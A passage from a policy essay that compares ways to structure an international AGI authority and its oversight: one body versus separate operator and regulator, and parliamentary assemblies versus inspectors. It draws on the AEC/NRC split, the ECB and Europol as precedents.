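The case shows that a regulator can keep a promoter's outlook after being separated from the promoter, and that a government directing both agencies can push them back together. It doesn't prove that the split failed. Nobody knows how the AEC would have handled the 1970s and 1980s, and much of what the investigators found at the NRC was poor inspection, which can happen at any regulator.

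### Three ways to build the authority

| Structure | Who approves the authority's next model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, two tracks as at the ECB | The council that runs the project | Fewest people see operating secrets | Overseers know least about the most capable AI |
| One body, stronger track for both functions | The same council, under closer scrutiny | One pool of experts, and no dispute over which rules apply | The authority still approves its own work |
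| Two bodies | A separate regulator | A refusal doesn't set back the regulator's own project | Needs a second expert team, which the operator may outmatch |

The first structure, which the ECB's example suggests, fits worst. It would make sense only for low-risk operations, such as running an old, well-understood model.

Applying the stronger track to both functions would improve oversight. Overseers would get records, hearings and an appointment vote for the operating arm too, and the authority could not avoid the five-week deadline for answering a question by calling it operational, as the ECB in effect did with the letters about Banif. But the stronger track still provides oversight mostly after the event. The deployment that went live in two weeks was under the ECB's rules for supervision, so this structure also needs the advance controls.

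Separating the operator from the regulator looks best, because the operator would then have to persuade someone with no stake in the launch. The usual objection is that there are too few top AI researchers to staff both bodies. The AEC's break-up suggests that giving the regulator a smaller team with full access to the operator's laboratories could partly solve this. Two bodies would also keep two sets of secrets and could blame each other after an accident, so the treaty should specify which one must report first.

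Separating the two bodies would achieve little if the same governments controlled both through the same voting rules. If Forethought's plan added a second body with the same rules, its American majority would control both. The regulator would need a different majority, its own budget and the power to license research models. If founding governments refused that, the single body with the stronger track and advance controls would be a better second choice than two bodies under the same control.

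### Who could stand in for a parliament

National parliaments are the easiest choice of overseer because they already exist. But each could question only its own government, and small countries' parliaments would struggle to follow the technical files.

An assembly of their members could look at the whole authority. The EU has tried this with its police agency, Europol, where a joint group of national and European parliamentarians has scrutinised the agency's work since 2017. That group can question Europol's leaders and request documents but can't dismiss anyone. An AGI assembly would also need at least the power to elect the safety chief and to delay a launch. Its members would still have full-time jobs at home, so they would depend heavily on staff.

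Auditors and technical inspectors, by contrast, could work inside the laboratories every day, but they have no mandate from voters to decide how much risk is acceptable. The treaty also has to guarantee their access, to avoid a dispute like the one between the European Court of Auditors and the ECB. The NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety could ask anything, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they were part-timers who generally met once a month, had a very small staff and had to rely on NRC employees to follow up their concerns.

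The authority also could not hand this work to its own models yet. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

A powerful specialist committee may start to defend the agency it oversees when only its members know the agency's secrets. From 1946, Congress gave its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy exclusive control over nuclear legislation and privileged access to secret information. On paper, the committee had far stronger oversight powers than ECON has ever had. Yet critics came to see it as an ally of the Atomic Energy Commission, and a different Senate committee handled the bill that broke the agency up.

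The most promising combination is a permanent inspectorate with full access that reports to an assembly of national parliamentarians. The inspectors would establish the facts before a launch, and the assembly would decide whether to use its power to delay it. Assembly members should rotate, and the inspectors should also send every national parliament a version of their reports without secrets, so that no single committee controls what others can learn. This arrangement is untested. If it failed, the first signs would probably appear in the inspectors' reports, either because the operating arm had started to limit what they could see or because the assembly had stopped acting on their findings.
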